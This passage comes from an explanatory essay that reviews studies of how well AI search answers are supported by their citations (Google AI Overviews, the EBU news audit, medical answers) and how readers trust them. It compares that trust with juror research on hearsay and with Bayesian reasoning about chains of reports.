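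Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. But the test showed that a tool can find the right article and still make up its URL, as Grok 3 often did. A broken link is therefore poor evidence that the claim is false. The tools also linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News. This hurts the original publisher, but a reader can check a claim almost as well against a faithful copy.

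Invented links now seem rare in at least one major product, Google's AI Overviews. A version of Google's Gemini model writes these summaries, which appear above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tried to download the pages that Google cited in several thousand Overviews in March and April 2026. Leaving out social media, they got text from more than 99% of the pages. A few of these may have been error pages, which also contain text, but invented links can hardly have been common. A chatbot that answers without searching can still invent references, so it helps to check whether it searched.

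### Citation recall and citation precision

The next thing to check is whether the page supports the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of the citations that support their statement. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about the Peace of Westphalia:

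| Statement | Cited pages | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The treaties ended the Thirty Years' War and date from 1648. | Page A covers the end of the war without a date; page B gives only the date | Yes, by A and B together |
| The war began in 1618. | Page C gives this year; page D is about another war | Yes, by C |
| Millions of people died in the war. | Page E does not mention deaths | No |
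| The peace talks took several years. | None | No |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as supporting, so precision is 60%. Page C counts because it fully supports its statement on its own. Pages A and B each support only part of the statement they share, but they count because together they support all of it. Neither measure takes into account that all four statements are true.

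Either measure can mislead on its own. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have very high recall, but almost none of its citations would be relevant. A ten-sentence answer with one good link would have perfect precision but only 10% recall.

In early 2023, Liu and his co-authors put 1,450 questions to each of four search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The judges also tended to rate answers with less accurate citations as more helpful. The researchers suspected this was because some products copied sentences straight from web pages, which made the citations accurate but often left the question unanswered. Those products are long out of date, but later audits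 still use much the same measures.

### Medical answers and news in 2025

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was near the better end of that range. About 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The second figure is higher because a single unsupported statement keeps an answer from being fully supported.

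The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 responses from May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses and a significant problem with sources in 31%. Source problems include claims that the cited page does not support, answers with no sources, and answers that credit a broadcaster without a link, so subtracting the 31% from 100% does not give citation recall.

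Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%. The study's design may also have raised the figure, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster, using phrases such as "according to", while linking to someone else or to nothing.

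A citation can look right but fail to support the answer. When asked why the Gulf of Mexico had a new name in the United States, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity also searched for reports by a Georgian broadcaster of Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, found none, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Courts allow this kind of inference from a missing entry in a hotel register, but Perplexity's search could easily have missed a report.

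Repeated tests suggest some progress. Among responses the BBC rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026.

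The closest thing to a successor is a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or sources, where the result depends more on the evaluator's standards.

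### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers had an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into 98,020 single facts. The same model then compared each fact with the text of all the pages that its Overview cited, and sorted the results into five groups:

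| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim, and what the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a page reported this |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m.; the pages gave only the usual length and the previous year's end time |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024; one page gave 2023 and another 2024 |
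| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; a page explained that it only loops around it |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival; no page mentioned AXS |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. Contradicted and conflicting claims account for 4.1 percentage points of that total. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sample verdicts, and both of the model's mistakes favored Google.

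The 11.0% probably overstates the problem in two ways. The researchers did not read videos or social media posts, which Overviews often cite. If those sources supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the Overviews that linked to them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check, so correct temperatures counted as errors. The figure understates the problem in another way, because an Overview cites eight pages on average and a claim passed if any of them supported it. A reader who opens only the link next to the claim will presumably find support less often.

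In April 2026 Oumi, a company that makes a claim-checking model and sells tools for building others, published a study it had done for the *New York Times*. It took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions that OpenAI wrote for testing models. About 91% of the Overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The cited sources supported only 67% of the claims. (Oumi calls the other third "hallucinated", by which it means unsupported by the source, and many of those claims may be true.)

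The one-third rate of unsupported claims is three times what Xu and colleagues found, although both studies examined the same product at nearly the same time. The studies used different queries. Trending searches are mostly about sports, entertainment and other subjects that many sites have just covered, while SimpleQA's questions are about less familiar facts, for which Google may have found only a page or two.

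The two studies also checked claims against different text. A link in an Overview often points to a particular passage, which the browser highlights. Oumi used only those passages, so it counted a claim as unsupported even if the page supported it two paragraphs further down. Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows what text Gemini receives, and that this text may include the rest of the page, or other pages that the Overview doesn't list.

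The unit of counting may matter just as much, since Oumi judged whole sentences and Xu and colleagues judged single facts. If a sentence contained three facts, each with an independent 89% chance of support, the sources would support the whole sentence only about 70% of the time (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89). Real sentences often contain fewer facts, and unsupported facts tend to occur together, so the difference in units can't explain the entire gap.

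Most of the gap disappears when whole Overviews are counted. In Xu and colleagues' data, 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim. In Oumi's data, 39% were right and fully supported, and at most another 9% were wrong but fully supported, so between 39% and 48% were fully supported. In both datasets, a reader who checked a whole Overview would find something unsupported more than half of the time.

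Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and has errors in its answer key. It prefers a smaller version whose answers its own researchers have checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. That reasonably answers the objection about the key, but not the one about unrepresentative questions. The key affects the 91% and 39% figures but not the 67%, because checking whether a page supports a claim doesn't require an answer key. Xu and colleagues' figures are the better guide for someone looking up last night's game, while Oumi's are better for someone looking up an obscure birthday.

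Oumi also compared Overviews from late 2025, which ran on Gemini 2, with those from early 2026, which ran on Gemini 3. The newer ones were right more often, but a smaller share of their claims had support.

### Medical questions

The kidney patient's question resembles the 3,611 health questions that Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built around realistic medical conversations. Google answered 96.4% of them with an Overview. The researchers used an earlier version of Oumi's claim-checking model to compare the Overviews' statements with the cited pages.

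The model found support for only 47.1% of the statements it could check. Its judgments were stricter than the human reviewers', so the researchers corrected for this and estimated the share at 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of everything in the Overviews. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

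Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of health claims, the highest share of any subject they examined, so the low figure here can't be due to the medical subject matter. Their health searches were trending searches and produced only 74 Overviews. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. Support was lower for those that demanded more clinical knowledge. Length alone seems to matter little, because the results barely changed when the researchers looked only at the shorter questions.

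| | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Unit | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages the Overview cites, except social media | Single fact | 89% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | Highlighted passages only | Sentence | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Realistic health questions | Pages cited for that statement | Statement with a citation | 57% (corrected) |

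Some Overviews had no links to check the answer against. This happened for 6.4% of the questions that the researchers classed as low-risk and 17.6% of the high-risk ones, such as possible emergencies.

### How often human authors get citations wrong

People also cite works that don't support what they write. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical journals with the works cited for them. Of about 32,000 citations, about 17% were wrong in some way and 8% were seriously wrong. An earlier review by the same researchers had put the overall error rate at about 25%.

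By this standard, the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found for everyday searches is unremarkable. But the comparison makes the Overviews look better than they should, because journal authors make harder claims than which director won an Oscar, and each of their citations had to support its claim without help from seven other pages. The medical Overviews are closer in subject matter, and about 43% of their cited statements lacked support. Even there, the studies define errors differently, so a precise ratio between human and machine error rates would mean little. Since people also make citation errors, a perfect score is the wrong thing to expect, and a reader of a medical journal also has reason to open the source before relying on a dose.

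### Whether the model used the page

A citation can pass every check so far and still misrepresent where the claim came from, because the model may have attached the document after producing the claim. A citation is *faithful* if the model used the cited document to produce the claim. *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested this by copying statements that a model had already made into documents it had not relied on, then asking it again. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for answering with retrieval.) The model often cited the altered documents, and the paper concluded that up to 57% of its citations could be unfaithful. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have read the statement in the altered documents the second time.

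The medical study offers indirect evidence. If Overviews took their content from good cited pages, those better supported by their citations should also have been more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and scores based on doctors' written criteria (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39% for the rest.

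The researchers suggest three possible reasons. The cited pages may be outdated or out of line with medical consensus, Gemini may rely mostly on its weights, or Google's system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. They could not tell which is right, and say this would require comparing these answers with the ones Gemini gives without retrieval. Oumi found that Gemini 3's answers were more often correct than Gemini 2's but less often supported by the cited pages. This would be expected if the newer model relied more on its weights, but other changes at Google could also have caused it.

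Faithfulness matters when pages disagree, though a reader with a good page that supports the claim may not care how the model found it. Suppose 17 pages give the new dose limit for the drug, 500 milligrams, and three old ones still give 1,000. A system that reads a selection of these pages before answering will probably say 500. A system that takes 1,000 from its weights and then searches for support can cite one of the three old pages. The claim is then supported, because a reader who opens the link will see 1,000 on the page.

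The remedy is to search again without the model's number. A search for the drug's name and "maximum dose kidney disease" will bring up pages with either limit, while adding "1,000 mg" favors the old pages. This takes no more time than opening the link, and it works whether or not the model reported the cited page accurately.

### Unreliable and AI-written pages

The broadcasters in the EBU study found many citations to real pages that were unsuitable as news sources. Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer a question about Elon Musk and presented the jokes as reporting. It also cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. ChatGPT and Copilot both relied on a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had said was spreading Russian disinformation. In July 2026, chatbots were still citing propaganda from an outlet under European Union sanctions, according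 to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether AI search uses worse sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues rated the sites cited in Overviews at 0.73 for credibility on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the first page of ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,500 searches and found that ordinary search was more likely to bring up government and educational sites. Agnoli and colleagues found that the health pages cited in Overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria, and came more often from commercial publishers such as WebMD.

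These results can be reconciled. Social media and similar sites made up 41% of the first-page links in Xu and colleagues' searches but only 14% of the links in Overviews, which partly explains the higher average. An Overview may well serve a person better than a Facebook post they would otherwise have clicked on, but it may be worse than a national health service's page. Xu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the quality of the sources and how well the claims were supported (a correlation of about 0.045).

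Pages written by AI are especially risky because they can turn a guess into a source. Suppose a website uses a model to produce thousands of short biographies, and the model makes up April 9, 1961 as the little-known researcher's date of birth. No other page gives a date. When someone asks a search-connected chatbot when the researcher was born, it finds this page, repeats the date and links to the page. The link works, the page supports the claim, and the chatbot did use it, but the date is still a guess. In the terms of Rule 805, this is hearsay within hearsay, and the model that produced the original statement had no basis for it.

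Retrieval software may even favor such pages. Grossman and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI-based retrieval favored AI-generated text over other documents. Those experiments used small, fixed collections of documents, so the effect on the open web could be larger or smaller.

Readers can't reliably recognize AI-written text by its style, but they can check where a page gets its information. A biography that names the researcher's university or links to an interview gives the reader something else to check. A page's age also helps, for the same reason that the federal rules limit their exception for old documents to those from before 1998. A page that an internet archive saved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is unlikely to contain a chatbot's guess. There may be no such page for a new drug or a young researcher.

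### True claims with bad citations, and supported claims that are false

Whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports it** | The treaty date, with a link to a good encyclopedia | The old dose limit, with a link to a label that the manufacturer has since replaced |
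| **The page does not support it** | The treaty date, with a link to a page about another treaty | An invented birthday, with a link to a page that gives no date |

True claims with bad citations are common. In Oumi's study, 52% of Overviews gave the right answer but contained at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support. The unsupported claim must often have been an extra detail, so not all of these Overviews lacked support for the answer itself. Oumi checked only the answers against the key, so nobody knows how many of the extra details were true.

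False claims that the cited page supports are harder to count, because an audit of support doesn't check whether the page is correct. The medical study comes closest to counting errors directly. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had written a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. Agnoli and colleagues don't report how many of those claims the cited pages supported. The lack of any relationship between support and accuracy suggests that checking the links alone would not have caught most of these claims.

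When none of the cited pages contains the claim, the claim is again unsourced, and how much the failed citation counts against it depends on the kind of fact. A bad link after the treaty date means little, because thousands of other pages give that date. The researcher's birthday is more doubtful after a bad link, because the software searched for pages about this person and would probably have cited one with the date if it had found one. The date then most likely came from the model's weights, and a model recalling an obscure birthday that way is often guessing.

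## How readers respond to claims with and without sources

Most readers don't open citations, even though doing so takes only a few seconds. They judge an answer by what is on the screen, such as a link, a confident tone or a label saying that AI wrote it. The hearsay rule exists partly because courts have long had a similar worry, that jurors will believe a secondhand statement too readily when they haven't seen the original speaker questioned. Psychologists began testing this in the early 1990s, and their results offer a comparison for the newer experiments with AI.

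### Whether jurors overvalue hearsay

In one of the first tests, *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (Miene, Park and Borgida, 1992), mock jurors watched a videotaped trial with the same circumstantial evidence. Some also saw an eyewitness testify, and others saw a hearsay witness who gave virtually the same facts. *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) summarizes the results. Jurors convicted less often after hearing the hearsay witness than after hearing the eyewitness. Adding the hearsay to the circumstantial evidence did not significantly change the conviction rate, and jurors rarely named it when asked which evidence mattered most. The researchers concluded that jurors had undervalued the hearsay, which seems fair because a secondhand account of what an eyewitness saw should count for something.

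Kovera and her co-authors used witnesses whose accuracy they could measure. Graduate students served as eyewitnesses. They watched two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer meets his client, and described them on video after one day, two days or a week. Other students, the hearsay witnesses, watched those videos and repeated what they had learned after another day or week. Then 162 undergraduates judged whether the lawyer had helped his client invent a defense. The eyewitness who waited a day recalled 30 events correctly, and the one who waited a week recalled 11. The hearsay witnesses averaged 13 after a day and about 5 after a week.

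In one experiment, undergraduates rated the accuracy of hearsay witnesses at 4.19 on average and eyewitnesses at 5.36, on what appears to be a nine-point scale. They gave higher ratings to hearsay witnesses who had waited a day than to those who had waited a week (4.69 against 3.54), although nobody told them about the delay. They rated the three eyewitnesses about equally, even though the best had remembered almost three times as much as the worst. The undergraduates were therefore better at judging hearsay, which the law generally keeps from jurors, than eyewitness testimony. But the quality of the hearsay made no difference to their verdicts.

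Sevier tested the four hearsay dangers by having 687 people recruited online read about a trial for the theft of CDs from a music store. A bystander testified that the store's manager had accused a man in a red hat. In some versions, the manager had left his glasses on the counter, the bystander had been listening to heavy metal through earbuds, or both. Other versions gave one or both of them a poor memory, a grudge or trouble with English color words. Participants rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45 when neither speaker had a defect, 3.88 when only the absent manager had one, 3.64 when only the bystander did, and 3.13 when both did. The difference between 3.88 and 3.64 could easily be due to chance, so participants seem to have given the absent manager's weaknesses about as much weight as the bystander's.

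It also made no difference whether the manager shouted the accusation as the thief ran off or made it calmly after some thought. The participants evidently did not consider the shouted accusation more reliable, although the law admits it as an excited utterance and excludes the calm one.

In that study, the defense lawyer's questions had exposed the manager's defects, which may have put jurors on guard. Sevier therefore ran a second study, with 149 people and no cross-examination. In this one, an employee saw a thief rob a convenience store, and the jurors heard the employee's account either directly or through one, two or three other people. In *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (2023), Sevier repeated the experiment with new participants and analyzed answers from 156 of them.

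| Who told the jurors what the employee saw | Likelihood of guilt, 1 to 7 (first study) | Guilty verdicts (first study, calculated from the published odds) | Strength of evidence, 1 to 7 (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 5.48 | 72% | 4.09 |
| The manager | 4.31 | 57% | 3.23 |
| The owner, who heard it from the manager | 3.21 | 45% | 2.88 |
| The owner's business partner, who heard it from the owner | 2.51 | 21% | 2.15 |

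Jurors trusted the account less with every retelling, without prompting from a lawyer. This goes against the assumption that they take hearsay at face value, but it doesn't show that they discounted it by the right amount. Sevier notes that no study had compared jurors' judgments with a calculation of how much the evidence should count. The verdicts can't show whether the discount was right, because jurors convict only when they are highly certain. Suppose the employee's identification has a 90% chance of being right and each retelling preserves it 95% of the time. After three retellings the chance is about 77% (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A juror who requires 90% would convict on the employee's own testimony and acquit on the business partner's, even though the evidence had weakened only moderately.

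Jurors also considered why they were hearing a statement secondhand. In another of Sevier's repeat studies, with 118 people in the analysis, a customer had witnessed the theft and called 911. Jurors rated the identification at 5.51 out of 7 when the customer testified, 4.69 when the 911 operator repeated it because the customer had died, and 3.83 when the operator repeated it because the prosecutor was keeping a weak witness away from cross-examination. These differences became less certain after a stricter statistical correction, but they make sense, since a lawyer who hides a witness probably expects the witness to do badly.

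People dislike hearsay partly for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Sevier gave 122 people a version of Sir Walter Raleigh's trial. When the nobleman who accused the defendant did not appear, 90% were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 53% when he testified. About two thirds of the dissatisfied people in the first group objected mainly to unfairness rather than the risk of a wrong verdict. A chatbot's answer about a treaty contains no accusation, so readers may lack one of jurors' reasons to be wary.

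These experiments probably overstate somewhat how well jurors judge secondhand statements. Participants read short summaries and did not deliberate, and Sevier's later studies excluded those who failed attention and comprehension checks, including 79 of the 201 people who read about Raleigh. Earlier research also found that jurors often overlook what gets lost when someone repeats a statement, such as the leading questions that drew an apparently spontaneous accusation from a child. People who receive a chatbot's answer without the prompt could similarly overlook how the prompt shaped it.

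### The effect of a link on trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In their study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. The chatbot gave GPT-4 answers cut to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the group. The researchers found the cited links by running each finished answer through a Google search, so the model had used none of them. For some participants, they replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions.

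Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the links were random. Random links earned less trust than relevant ones, and five citations earned no more trust than one. The effect was small. The number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, as calculated from the published test statistic. The test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than it looks.

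Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. All the text came from Google's AI Overviews, but the researchers presented some of it as ordinary search results. People trusted the same information less, and were less willing to share it with a friend, when they believed AI had produced it. Adding reference links raised their trust in the AI version, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

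The two experiments produced different results on whether people notice bad links. In Ding and colleagues' study, holding the mouse over a citation showed its web address, and a random address could look obviously wrong. An invented reference usually looks relevant to the answer, which may be why it raises trust as much as a real one, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Li and Aral had nearly 5,000 participants, enough for even a slight difference to be statistically significant, so their results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

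Links raised trust most among people with less education. In a later article, *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) add that the effect was stronger among people who did not work in technology. They conclude that these groups are more vulnerable to errors in AI search.

A link that nobody has opened is usually poor evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product attaches a link to 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. A link then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and would raise a credence of 0.70 only to 0.71. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in Google's health answers often don't support the statements they are cited for. A patient who trusts a dose limit more because it has a footnote number is probably making a mistake, unless the patient opens the link.

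Readers also respond to other people's opinions. Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, but picked the figures at random, from 65% to 95% for one group and from 5% to 35% for another. High figures raised trust and low ones reduced it, although they contained no information about the answer. On a real website, such ratings might carry some information about a restaurant or a recipe, but they would be little help in checking an obscure birthday, because few of the people who clicked "helpful" could have known whether the date was right.

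### How often people open the sources

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study only had to move the mouse over a citation to check it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than those who saw one.

Participants who checked citations more often also gave lower ratings. The researchers had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Doubt may lead people to check, but checking could also cause doubt, for example when a citation leads to a strange web address, and the study can't separate the two. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. Some people probably click because they already believe the answer and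 want to read further, so a click doesn't always mean that someone is checking.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to check even less. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of how Americans used Google, which found that users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Users clicked a link inside the summary in only about 1% of visits. Aral and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the median share of searches that ended without a click was 80% with an AI Overview and 60% without one.

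The summaries may not have caused the whole difference in clicks. In 2025, Aral and colleagues ran about 12,000 searches in each of 243 countries. Google showed an AI Overview for 60% of the questions but only 12% of the searches meant to reach a particular website. Someone who types the name of a bank already intends to click, so people who see no summary are more likely to have been going to click anyway.

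A low click rate is also not always a sign of misplaced trust. Someone who looks up the date of the Peace of Westphalia and reads "1648" has little reason to open a source. Clicking matters more when the answer is a dose limit, but overall click rates can't show whether people click more in such cases. Sometimes readers have no source to click. Overviews showed references for 92% of searches unrelated to Covid but only 50% of searches about it. Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews without citations were most common for long and clinically demanding questions.

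Participants in laboratory studies know that someone is studying their trust, and most have no stake in the answer. They also use the system for only a few minutes, too briefly to be misled by an error and learn from it. Ding and colleagues point out that higher reported trust doesn't always lead people to rely on a system more. A person might rate their trust in an answer about a drug 8 out of 10 and still call a pharmacist to check.

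### Comparing readers with jurors

Readers discount AI answers in partly the same way that jurors discount hearsay. They trust a text less when they believe AI wrote it, and less still when it has no links. The experiments used different scales and tasks, so we can't tell which discount is larger. But jurors adjusted theirs for things that affect reliability, such as missing glasses or an extra retelling. In Li and Aral's experiment, readers trusted text less when it was labeled as AI, even though it was identical to the supposed search results. That discount depended only on the label, and an invented link could offset some of it.

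One likely reason is that the jurors knew how the information reached them. A witness who says "the manager told me" reveals that the statement is secondhand. A chatbot gives the researcher's birthday in the same form whether it comes from a university biography, a chain of copied web pages or a guess. Jurors could also notice when a hearsay witness recalled very little, but a model's guess can look complete.

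A reader's task may also affect how carefully they judge a source. Sevier suggests that jurors examine absent speakers because a trial gives them the goal of judging credibility, which they then apply to everyone whose words they hear. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dose, by contrast, wants to know the dose. If this explanation is right, deciding to judge the source before using the answer might make a reader more careful, but the AI experiments did not test this.

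Readers can also err by trusting too little. A person who doubts the date of the Peace of Westphalia because a model supplied it is being too skeptical. The same person may not be skeptical enough about a little-known person's birthday, especially if there is a link beside it. A general attitude of trust or suspicion toward AI will be wrong for one of these two claims.

### Changes in wording and display

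A model's wording can hide how uncertain it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

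Aral and colleagues describe experiments in which people who used an AI search tool asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used ordinary search. An opinionated tone from the AI tool tended to strengthen its users' existing beliefs.

Evidence is mixed on highlighting, in which a system colors the parts of an answer where the model has high or low confidence. Li and Aral showed people some answers with only low-confidence passages marked in orange, and others with high-confidence passages also marked in green. Both kinds of highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answers. Any coloring may remind people that the model can be wrong, even the green that designers presumably hope will reassure them.

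Two other experiments, which Aral and colleagues summarize, had more encouraging results. AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied too much on the model when it was wrong. Highlighting the model's confidence reduced this overreliance without slowing people down. These results may be consistent with Li and Aral's, because a display can lower trust in general and still improve decisions when the model is wrong. But lower trust may also lead people to reject good answers. A useful display has to lower trust in the false birthday more than in the treaty date, and an average trust rating doesn't measure that difference.

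Coloring text by a model's confidence helps readers only if that confidence is reliable, and wrong answers often come with high stated confidence. Showing an outdated dose limit in green could do more harm than showing it in plain text.

Aral and colleagues recommend marking claims on which good sources disagree and linking every important claim to the passage that supports it. These links would make checking faster, and they hope the links would encourage people to read further. But many links in Google's Overviews already lead to a highlighted passage, and faster checking helps only people who click the links.

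## Setting a degree of belief and deciding whether to act on it

A reader can use simple arithmetic to set a separate degree of belief for each AI claim, then decide whether it is high enough for their purpose. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Combining the evidence

The earlier calculation about Wulky Wilkinsen, the supposed crime kingpin, used Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a credence after new evidence:

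odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability p is the same as odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again: 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80.

Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, point out that the likelihood ratio fits the legal idea of relevance. Federal Rule of Evidence 401 treats evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves that probability unchanged, so it is not relevant under the rule.

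The starting odds should come from how often models are right about that kind of claim, not from how convincing the answer sounds. Suppose a model is right on 98% of questions about famous treaties and says the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648. The starting odds that it is right are 49 to 1. A reader who remembers that the treaty ended the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, can check whether the date fits. The right date will certainly fit, and perhaps one wrong date in ten would too, so a fit multiplies the odds by 10. They rise to 490 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

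Most checks don't come with a measured ratio. *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin* (Friedman, 1992), a comment on Schum's later work, suggests a way to estimate one. Jurors may find it easier to imagine the stories that could have led to a statement, and ask how likely each one is, than to reason backward from the statement to whether it is true.

There are at least three possible explanations for the birthday the model gives. The model may have learned the researcher's real birthday from a page, learned a wrong date from a page, or guessed because no page gives the real one. If it repeats April 9, 1961 in several fresh sessions, a guess becomes much less likely, but a page with a wrong date would explain the repetition as well as a page with the right one.

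### Reports of reports

Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. They will confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Their confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a credence from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose a second person, just as reliable, has heard only the first person's report and passes it on. If the claim is true, the second person will confirm it with probability 0.82, because either both get it right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both get it wrong and the errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the claim is false, the second person will confirm it with probability 0.18, when exactly one of them makes a mistake. The ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, roughly half what it was for the first person's report. After a third person it is 3.1, and after a tenth it is 1.2, so the tenth person's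 report is hardly evidence at all.

Schum and Martin call this kind of reasoning *cascaded inference*, because each step depends on the one before. Friedman notes that when hearsay passes through several speakers, much the same considerations apply to each of them. He also shows that one could divide the process endlessly, since a memory might go wrong at any nanosecond. A reader needs to consider only the steps they have some reason to doubt.

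Errors rarely cancel out when a question has many possible answers. A typist who miscopies a wrong birthday will almost never restore the right one. The earlier estimate of 73% for a birthday passed along three links therefore left out cancellation. For a yes-or-no question, starting from even odds, the estimate would be 76%, because a second error reverses the first.

One unreliable person can make a whole chain of reports weak evidence. If the first person is right 99% of the time and the second only 60%, the ratio for the whole chain is just under 1.5, although the first person's word alone would have had a ratio of 99. Schum and Martin show that a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link, and that the weak link's position doesn't matter provided that each step depends only on the one before. Phillips and Hahn, in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, study whether the order of good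 and bad reporters can cause reasoning errors. Swapping the reporters doesn't change the ratio when each is as reliable about true claims as about false ones, as in this example.

When a chatbot summarizes a web page, the summary is the last step at which errors can enter before the information reaches the reader. Opening the page removes that step, so reading the source is worth the trouble even if the chatbot usually summarizes correctly.

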